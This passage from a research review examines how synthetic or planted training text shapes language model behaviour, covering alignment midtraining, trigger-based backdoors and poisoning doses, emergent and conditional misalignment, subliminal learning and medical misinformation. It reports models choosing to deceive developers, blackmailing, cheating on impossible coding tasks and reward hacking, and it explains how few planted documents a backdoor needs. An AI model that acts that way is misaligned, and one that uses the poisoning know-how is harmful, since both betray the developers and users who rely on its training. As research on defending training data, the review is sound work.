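Removing text about AI lowered harmful choices as well, by 14 points on the matching scenarios and 18 on the others. This supports the hypothesis, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so we can't tell which part of the removed text caused the drop.

Both models given added documents scored 3 or 4 points lower on the benchmarks, whichever kind of behaviour the documents described. The drop is therefore little evidence about the effect of the content. It could come from displaced web text, a different order of the training data or chance.

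### Why ordinary AI-written pages are a different case

The documents contained about 2 million tokens for each of the 2,671 scenarios they covered. If ordinary AI-written pages made up the same 1% of a corpus, it would contain almost nothing on these dilemmas. In the mixture formula, the context share was very high in the experiment but would be very low on the web, even with the same ε.

Tice and colleagues also found that the effect depends on how closely the documents match the test. They replaced the scenario documents with two collections of fiction, at 1% to 2% of the midtraining text. One consisted of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion. The other consisted of new stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both collections reduced harmful choices much less than the scenario documents did. The fiction was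 synthetic and showed good behaviour, and the first collection was about AI, but little of it concerned an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers. If text that close to the subject has a weak effect, AI-written pages on unrelated topics, such as kitchen appliances, should have an even weaker one, at least on this test.

The baseline model, trained on unchanged text, also left unusually large room for improvement. After post-training, and with a system prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 34% of the time. Under the same prompt, three public models of similar size chose it less often, with rates of 19% for Llama 2 7B, 13% for OLMo 3 7B and 8% for OLMo 2 7B. These models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, including how much text they were trained on. Still, OLMo 2 did slightly better than the experimental model given 1% of documents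 on well-behaved AI, which chose the harmful action 9% of the time. A developer with a stronger training recipe might gain much less from adding such documents and lose less from unfavourable text.

Each condition had only one training run. The paper's error margins of 1 or 2 points cover variation between eight wordings of the prompt, but not between runs. A 36-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a 6-point gap could be.

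Deception is one of several subjects the test covers, but the test does not measure honesty. The model picks a letter to say which of two actions an AI would take, so it never makes a statement that could be true or false.

### When the documents arrive

If only the documents' share of all training text mattered, fewer documents would have a smaller effect. Tice and colleagues also trained models that received documents only in midtraining, or only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens added after midtraining. Both groups got about 500 million tokens of documents, or 0.09% of their training text, compared with 1% for the models that received documents throughout. The table gives harmful choices on the scenarios with matching documents. The post-trained models had the system prompt asking for honest and harmless conduct.

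| Added documents | Overall share | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45% | 34% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 1% | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI, midtraining only | 0.09% | 67% | 42% |
| Badly behaved AI, final stage only | 0.09% | 74% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 0.09% | 6% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI, final stage only | 0.09% | 1% | 9% |

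In the base models, a tenth of the documents had a larger effect if they came late in training. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of harmful choices to 74%, which guessing can't explain. These late comparisons are better controlled than the original one, because the models with and without the documents came from the same pretraining run. The documents made up half of the training text in the final stage, so their share of a stage seems to predict the effect on a base model better than their share of the whole corpus does.

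Post-training reduced the excess of harmful choices over the unmodified model from 29 percentage points to 9 for the documents added last. For the documents added throughout, it reversed the effect, and the finished assistant chose the harmful action 21% of the time, against 34% for the unmodified one. The gap was similar on the scenarios without matching documents, at 15% against 31%. A developer who had tested only these two assistants would have concluded that stories about dangerous AI make a model safer.

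One explanation is that exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away, as Li and colleagues suggested for toxic forum posts. But the same model's rate of harmful choices also dropped sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. The share of documents about badly behaved AI had stayed the same, and the researchers could not find a reason for the drop. Repeated runs would be needed to show whether the reversal is real.

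The differences between the models persisted through post-training, but that training barely addressed the tested behaviour. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and had little to do with deception or power-seeking by an AI. It also included no reinforcement learning. Training on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises left the rates roughly unchanged. However, the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful more generally.

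A later experiment found that early text has a more lasting effect. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents, following a written set of values, and inserted them into the documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. They trained two models of 3 billion parameters on the same 500 billion tokens, one with the reflections spread throughout and the other with them saved for the end. After identical post-training, the model with reflections throughout chose fewer harmful actions in moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. The model that got them only at the end did no better than one without any. The gap between early and late reflections was about 4 points in a smaller pair of models and 19 points in the larger pair.

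Tice's results after post-training partly agree, since documents spread throughout did better than documents in midtraining alone (9% versus 14%, or 13% versus 24% without a system prompt). But the models that saw documents throughout also received eleven times as many, and documents added only in the final stage did about as well. Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections late was enough for resistance to jailbreaks. There may be no single best or worst time to add a given text to training.

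The reflections made up only 0.55% of the corpus, but they were all of the text that followed a special marker in pretraining. The same marker introduced the assistant's replies in post-training. The effect shrank when the later conversations did not match the character in the reflections. Web text has no such marker, though transcripts of chats with AI assistants might play a similar role.

### Larger models and harder tests

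In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model of 2025. The researchers trained two copies of the model on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents, one copy on each kind. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide the effect.

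On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps and far fewer harmful choices overall. On seven tests in a chat format, the differences mostly disappeared. The model trained on stories of well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on stories of badly behaved AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On all seven tests, both scored at least as high as the model with no added documents. On agent tests, such as impossible coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

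This seriously challenges the view that text about AI sets an assistant's general character. If both kinds of story help a little, a plausible reason, which the researchers suggest, is that they make AI misbehaviour more familiar. The researchers also concede that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that adding the documents earlier might have had a more lasting effect. Minder and colleagues' findings make the second possibility more credible, though their models were much smaller and had no reinforcement learning.

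In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later training disagrees with the documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks decide which crew gets each trading run. Some base models read documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 assignments in which both principles gave the same answer, so the examples did not show which one to follow.

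The documents determined which principle each model followed when the two conflicted. After 190 million tokens of documents, a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 90% of these cases, and its counterpart chose the cheapest crew in 92%. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle, charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and cheapest-crew choices in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. The documents' effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first.

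The models only partly adopted rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. In most conditions the researchers trained a single model, and a made-up shipping office is far from the decisions that worry safety researchers. But the result suggests that a shift caused by pretraining text should matter mainly where post-training leaves a choice open. The earlier text can decide such a choice, whereas a few post-training examples of the right behaviour can override a great deal of it. Ordinary synthetic text would presumably also affect the choices left open, provided that it contains anything relevant to them.

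Other work from 2026 has found mixed results. Baines and colleagues cite a study by Anthropic researchers in which documents about Claude's principles improved behaviour on new agentic tests, with effects that could persist through reinforcement learning. They also cite a study in which such documents helped less when someone actively pressured the model.

### Junk posts in increasing doses

To find a threshold, researchers must raise the amount of added text in steps. Baines and colleagues did this with their documents, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, but the dose affected behaviour less than the mix of fine-tuning examples did. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) used Twitter posts to vary the share of junk in a model's training text. They continued pretraining four finished assistants, of 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the posts, then repeated a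 short round of instruction tuning. Their main definition of junk was a post with under 30 tokens and over 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. People presumably wrote nearly all the posts, since they date from 2021 to 2023.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The harmful-request score measures how readily a model follows harmful instructions, and the psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice personality test. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

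| Junk share | Accuracy on science questions | Long-document score | Harmful-request score | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

A junk share of 20% changed each of these scores by less than one point. At 50%, the harmful-request score had risen by 21 points and the long-document score had fallen by 10. Taken at face value, these results put the 5-point tolerance threshold between 20% and 50% for those two measures, and between 50% and 80% for science questions. The psychopathy score improved at 50% but became much worse at 80%, so it has no clear threshold.

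Even without junk, though, training on the comparison posts made the model much worse. It raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, and replacing all of those posts with junk raised it by about as much again. The researchers also tried a second definition of junk, in which a language model judged whether each post was superficial or attention-seeking. With that definition, the harmful-request score was already 83.8 when the model trained only on comparison posts, and it was 84.4 when the model trained only on junk. The two sets of comparison posts gave harmful-request scores 16 points apart, a difference nearly as large as the effect of junk in the table.

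Length explains much of the effect on safety. When the researchers separated the two parts of their main definition, length and popularity, short posts raised the harmful-request score by 28.6 points compared with long ones, while popular posts raised it by only 6.4 compared with unpopular ones. On science questions, popularity had the larger effect, lowering scores by 16.6 points compared with 10 for length. AI-written web pages are neither especially short nor especially popular, so these results don't directly apply to them.

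The setting also differs from pretraining. The researchers trained finished assistants on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, after the models had already seen trillions of tokens. A junk share of 20% therefore means 20% of a brief final stage, and it doesn't show that a pretraining corpus could contain 20% junk without harm. If late text has as much influence here as it had on Tice's base models, the experiment probably overstates the effect the same posts would have inside a large corpus.

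The damage was hard to undo. Xing and colleagues took the model trained only on junk and retrained it on 50,000 instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. It still scored 17 points worse than the original assistant on both science questions and harmful requests. Some of that gap comes from continued training on any kind of post, since training on the comparison posts alone had worsened the scores by 5 and 7 points.

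The researchers did not test honesty, so these results don't bear on it. The lower accuracy on science questions isn't good evidence that the model had learned false claims, because in most of its wrong answers it had skipped its reasoning, usually by answering without any.

### False medical claims

A pretraining experiment on medical misinformation, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, bears more directly on truthfulness. Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and inserted them into The Pile, a widely used open training corpus. According to TechSpot, misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of three topics in each altered version of the corpus. Models trained on these versions gave more misinformation on the targeted topic and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

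The researchers then lowered the contamination share to 0.001% by replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a scholarly review, adds that the harmful completions came in response to adversarial prompts and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. This is the clearest case so far of a model's behaviour changing without a change in its average scores.

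The size of the shift is harder to judge. The 4.8% increase might be relative or in percentage points. If a model had given harmful answers 10% of the time, the rate would rise to 10.5% in the first case and about 15% in the second. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the lowest dose, but a model trained on the clean corpus also makes mistakes, and the effect of the dose can't be judged without that model's error rate.

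The planted articles made up only 0.001% of the corpus, but their context share was certainly higher. Suppose that text about vaccine safety made up 0.01% of the corpus. The planted articles would then be 10% of that text, and all of them would push the model toward false claims. By the mixture formula, that could raise the rate of false claims in this context by up to 10 percentage points. On those assumptions, an effect of a few points would not require the model to be unusually vulnerable.

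If 2.4% of a corpus is AI-written, the rough estimate for a pooled crawl, then about one in 2,400 of those ordinary AI-written pages would have to be an article of vaccine misinformation to supply the same dose, which is conceivable. But people wrote false claims about vaccines long before ChatGPT, so the effect of AI-written pages depends on how accurate they are compared with the pages they replace. Alber and colleagues used deliberately false articles. If most AI-written pages about vaccines repeat mainstream medical advice, more of them could make a model's answers more accurate. Dolezal and colleagues found no rise in false claims, but their study was small and not specific to medicine.

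The study is framed as a deliberate attack, and NYU Langone, a New York medical centre that publicised the work, describes it as an evaluation of selective data poisoning. Such attacks may depend more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the corpus, which is another reason not to treat 0.001% as a threshold for accidental contamination. The researchers' remedy was to check the model's answers, leaving the corpus unchanged. They used a program that compared the medical claims in each answer with a database of established relationships. It caught 92% of the harmful answers, but about a fifth of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

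Models can also learn invented facts from synthetic documents not meant as an attack. Baines and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that implanted beliefs in models by fine-tuning them on such documents. They also note that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations, the subject of the 2026 paper *Negation neglect*. If a model gives too little weight to the word "not", a page that debunks a myth could make the model more likely to repeat it. A count of false claims in a corpus would then underestimate how much misinformation a model can learn from it.

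### Being wrong and lying

A model that learns from its corpus that a vaccine is dangerous, and then says so, is wrong but not lying by the MASK benchmark's definition. The medical study measured harmful and false content, so its results don't show whether the model's honesty changed. Training on the same corpus could even lower the rate of lying on some questions, if the model came to believe claims it had previously made only under pressure.

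Of these experiments, OpenAI's test of its three models comes closest to measuring honesty. The researchers used real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations that had reliably led models to deceive the user. Each model wrote the next reply, and another model checked its reasoning for deception. The models trained on the two kinds of story about AI scored about the same, and neither was more deceptive than the model trained without the stories. This test measures lying more directly than a multiple-choice scenario does, because it looks for a mismatch between a model's reasoning and what it tells the user. But the researchers varied text about AI behaviour, much of it fictional, and did not vary the share of ordinary AI-written text.

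Minder and colleagues report a change in how much their models valued truthfulness. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep access to the drug. Models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest of 16 values, while all the others ranked learning and creativity highest. A preference for truthfulness in hypothetical cases might make a model more honest with users, but the researchers did not check whether the models' answers were true.

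A model's stated values may not predict its behaviour. In the shipping experiment, the model that switched to the cheapest crew after 164 contrary examples made the charter's choice 13% of the time, down from 90%. Yet it still recited the charter, endorsed it and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit about as often as the model that did follow them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar split. It used synthetic documents to convince a model that reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, is compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to keep the model from becoming harmful in other ways after it learned to cheat. The model defended the belief even in debates and under adversarial prompting, but the belief did not prevent the wider harm. An interview or questionnaire about honesty could similarly miss a change in behaviour.

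## Whether clean data dilutes a harmful influence

Measuring contamination as a share of the corpus is useful only if the same unwanted pages have less effect when mixed with more clean text. This dilution happens for some behaviours. For others, the number of unwanted documents matters more than their share, and in a few experiments clean data made a harmful influence stronger. Nearly all of the evidence comes from text that researchers planted on purpose, so it helps explain when a percentage is the right unit but can't give a threshold for ordinary AI-written pages.

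### When the number of documents matters

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether more clean text weakens a poisoning attack. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

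The context share explains this result. The trigger never occurs in clean text, so all the text that follows it comes from the planted documents, however large the corpus is. An ideal learner would write gibberish after the trigger at any ε above zero. A real network also has to train on the pairing enough times to learn it, so a minimum number of planted documents is still needed.

More clean text would dilute the planted documents if they used an everyday phrase, because the clean text would contain that phrase too. Suppose that the phrase occurs once in every 10 million tokens of clean text and that 250 planted documents follow it with gibberish. A corpus of 12 billion tokens contains 1,200 clean uses of the phrase, so the context share is 17%. A corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 26,000 clean uses, which reduces the context share to 1%.

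The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But the extra examples were harmless instructions, and the number of refusals in the data always equalled the number of planted examples. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant clean data doesn't dilute an attack, but the researchers didn't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

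Clean training afterwards did weaken the effect. The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text alone. The trigger's success rate started near 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The formula for an ideal learner doesn't predict this, since the clean text gave no examples of the trigger followed by English, so networks evidently lose some of what they learned once the examples stop. Synthetic text included by accident has less chance to lose its influence this way, because developers usually shuffle it through the whole corpus.

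### What survives post-training

The 72 models never went through post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested whether planted behaviours survive post-training. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted, and then trained them as assistants with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

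| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Survived post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the text of the prompt | Yes | Yes, more so in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring one product, or repeating a false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish attack also survived at a share of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but not clearly at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. This is consistent with the later study, in which 420,000 tokens were enough and about 168,000 were not.

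Post-training probably removed the third behaviour because safety training deals directly with harmful requests, while nothing in it contradicted the other three. Similarly, in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, a few later examples overrode the earlier documents on whatever those examples covered. The models may also have been too weak to learn the third behaviour, as they often wrote incoherent text when its trigger appeared. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that effects planted at 0.1% survived clean post-training more strongly in larger models, so the absence of one behaviour in small models is limited reassurance.

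The attack in the last row of the table is the closest to ordinary synthetic text, because it needs no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues targeted 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. If they divided the planted text evenly, each comparison got about 1 million tokens. Ordinary text comparing the same two printer brands, for example, must be far rarer than that in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, so the context share was probably close to 100%. AI-written reviews could similarly affect a model's opinion of a product with few human reviews, if most of the AI-written ones favoured the same side.

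### Misalignment that clean data hides

Emergent misalignment is the spread of a narrow bad habit to a model's general behaviour, and it can be extreme. For example, models trained to give users insecure code without warning them have praised Nazis, lied about facts and given dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Mixing in enough good examples can prevent misaligned answers on standard tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports training on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. Broad misalignment appeared only once the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. However, an internal feature linked to misaligned behaviour was already active at 5%, when the tests showed no misaligned answers.

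*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the bad behaviour can persist but appear only when a cue is present. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked open-ended questions unrelated to code. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. They then added a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the format of the insecure code examples.

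| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, multiplying the share of bad data by 4.5 added less than 3 points. The share of bad data within code-like text again accounts for this. The harmless examples were ordinary chats, so nearly all the code-like training text was bad in both mixtures. The harmless chats taught the model how to behave in chats but did little to correct its behaviour in code-like settings.

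The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes that contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, did not fall, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the problem.

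On some questions, the dose had an unexpected effect. When the user offered to grant one wish, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less often as the share of insecure code rose over part of the range. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap. This complicates the idea of a tolerance threshold, because a model trained on 50% insecure code could show less harm than one trained on 20%.

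Harmless training reduced misaligned answers much more when it came after the bad data than when it was mixed in. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, compared with 22% for the mixture. The 0.41% rate was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

A model can learn to confine its bad behaviour to certain contexts even when it is trained only on harmful examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three open models on harmful medical advice alone, with the same formatting instruction in every request. The models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time when a question included the instruction and at most 1% of the time when it did not. Adding harmless medical advice to the training data left both ranges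 almost unchanged.

This kind of confinement therefore doesn't always require contrast. The experiment is weaker evidence that clean data can't dilute the harm, because it had only 423 harmless examples and 1,247 harmful ones, so the harmless share never exceeded about a quarter. Confinement was also less complete for risky financial advice, where models misbehaved 6% to 16% of the time without the instruction. Saxena suggests that finance overlaps more with general knowledge.

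### When clean data strengthens the harm

In the experiments so far, the bad examples had a clear effect by themselves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied examples that had little effect alone, and found that adding clean examples could make that effect strong. The title refers to homeopathy, which claims that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

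The extra training time doesn't explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the full mixture produced no German, and using twenty times as many of Michael's lists produced at most 4%. The table gives this result and two others for the same model, all measured with the cue present.

| Trait | Poisoned data alone | Poisoned and clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% (5,000 examples) | 72.0% (100,000 clean examples added) |
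| Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% (600 examples) | 71.9% (20,000 clean examples added) |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% (970 examples) | 15.7% (80% of the 970 replaced by clean examples) |

In the last row, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks, and the cue was a system prompt that encouraged the model to satisfy the grader. Cutting the poisoned examples from 970 to 194 more than doubled the misaligned answers. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

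Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. Clean lists show the same task without German. That leaves the name as the only explanation. In their formula, the fraction of the trait that the student shows when it sees the cue is

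L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the cue.

With the values the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 5,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 0.63, and adding unlimited matched examples raises it to 0.77. Adding unrelated data leaves L at 0.03.

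The formula also predicts a peak when the total number of examples is fixed. In the experiment with 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were. For perfectly matched clean data, the formula predicts a peak when 50% of the lists are poisoned, so it matches the shape of the curve better than the location of the peak.

Several conditions limit the effect. When the researchers removed the names from the data, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. The effect was also weaker when the clean data did not closely resemble the poisoned data. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matched clean examples with general instructions lowered misaligned answers from 15.7% to 9.7%, and using maths problems instead lowered them to 6.0%. The German experiment needed about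 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

Adding more clean data reduced the effect again once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With enough poisoned examples, the effect appeared without any clean data. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. This may be why clean data made so little difference in Saxena's experiment, where the examples showed the harmful behaviour openly and taught it without any contrast.

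None of this involved pretraining. The language experiments used two small assistants, and almost all of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Michael's lists could carry a preference for German because of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. If this happened easily on the web, checking AI-written pages for bad content would miss part of their influence.

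A student model can pick up a teacher's trait very strongly, but this depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. With the most restricted form of LoRA, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with only 3% when training could change every parameter. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the trait, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than LoRA. Pretraining changes every parameter, which made transmission weaker in these experiments, but it also uses an enormous amount of data, which made transmission stronger.

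The relationship between the teacher and student models matters more for web text. Cloud and colleagues argued in the original study that if both models start from the same parameters, training on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes weaker transfer between different models to parts of the signal that are specific to one model.

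*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured this with small base models trained on number sequences. It counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
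| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point. One pair with different initial parameters and data order showed a rise of 61 points, but for most unrelated pairs the typical effect was close to zero. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training so long that the student became worse at predicting text.

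Unbiased data seems to dilute subliminal learning quickly when no cue distinguishes the biased data. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the effect nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait. In a pooled web corpus, well over 90% of the text comes from sources other than the biased teacher.

Traits pass between unrelated models more readily through prose. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary questions, and filters remove every answer that mentions the preferred thing. Student models from other families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that these answers keep subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often spot by reading. If so, phantom transfer is closer to ordinary learning from slanted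 text than to learning from a hidden code, and it could also happen with web pages.

### Share, count and contrast on the ordinary web

Subliminal learning is the least worrying of these effects when AI-generated text enters a web corpus by accident. Nobody designed that text to influence a model, and it comes from many models with different quirks. A new model also usually starts from random parameters unrelated to those of the models that wrote the text. If ten models each supply a tenth of a 2.4% synthetic share, a quirk that only one of them has reaches 0.24% of the corpus, while a habit they all have reaches the full 2.4%. Shared habits, such as stock refusals and an upbeat tone, are therefore a greater concern than any one model's hidden preferences. Subliminal learning is a more realistic risk for developers who fine-tune a model on data written by another version of the same model.

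For overall quality, a percentage does seem to be the right unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text with varying amounts of random corruption and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

If damage grows as ε^a, where ε is the harmful share of the training data, it can be proved that a must normally be 2 when the training objective depends smoothly on ε. This agrees with the ε² term in *Strong Model Collapse*. Raising the share from 2% to 10% would then multiply the damage by 25. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time, so a curve fitted to one model may not predict another. The share can also affect what a model learns, as *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a threshold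 in the mixing ratio.

The context share is a better guide than ε to whether a particular behaviour will change. But where people have written almost nothing about a subject, the context share is already high, and the outcome depends on whether the model has seen enough examples to learn from.

Accidental synthetic text grows with the corpus, unlike an attacker's fixed set of 250 documents. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has about 15 billion pages if each page has 1,000 tokens. If 2.4% of them are AI-written, that is 360 million pages. An oddity that occurs in one of every 1.4 million of those pages, in a context that no other page covers, would appear about 250 times, which was enough for the gibberish attack. A larger corpus could therefore teach a model a rare habit that a smaller one with the same ε would not.

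That comparison is a worst case because the 250 documents all taught one simple response to one distinctive phrase, while accidental oddities vary in wording and are rarely so consistent. Old spam was also full of strange pairings, and most of what models learned from them was presumably harmless or came up too rarely for anyone to notice.

The web also provides unplanned contrast, because AI-written pages often have recognisable features, such as stock phrases and a uniform structure, and human-written pages cover the same subjects without them. A model could learn to associate an assistant's habits with those features and show the habits mainly when a prompt has the same features. Adding human text would then reduce the habits in most contexts but tie them more specifically to chat-like prompts, and people use the finished assistant in chat. Nobody has tested this in pretraining.

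Something similar happens by accident in post-training. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined leading models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and found behaviours that depended on incidental cues, such as rejecting true facts when a question came in a particular format. They trace such failures to distinct chunks of training data in which a format or phrasing happened to accompany one kind of answer. A test that used a different format would have missed these failures.

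## How to measure a tolerance threshold

Nobody has yet trained a set of models that differ only in how much ordinary AI-written web text their training data contained. This experiment is possible with current methods, but the main difficulty is that chance differences between training runs may be larger than the effect of a few per cent of synthetic text.

### The corpora

Suppose a developer builds five corpora in which AI-written pages supply 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the tokens. These pages should come from a real crawl, because pages generated for the experiment would reflect only the few models and prompts used to make them. The developer pairs each AI-written page with a human-written one that has the same topic, a similar length and a similar score from a quality classifier. Every corpus contains one page from each pair, so raising the AI-written share only means replacing more human-written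 pages with their AI-written matches.

In another corpus, random tokens replace 10% of the text. This control shows how much a model changes just because it trains on less human writing. If AI-written pages move the refusal rate by 4 points and random tokens move it by 1, roughly 3 points come from the content of the AI-written pages.

Strict matching would exclude chats with AI assistants, which have almost no human-written counterparts but probably the highest context share. The developer therefore needs another corpus in which 10% of pages are AI-written and drawn from the crawl without matching. The 0% corpus is also hard to build because detectors miss some AI text. Using only human pages from before ChatGPT would solve that problem but make the human pages older than the AI-written ones.

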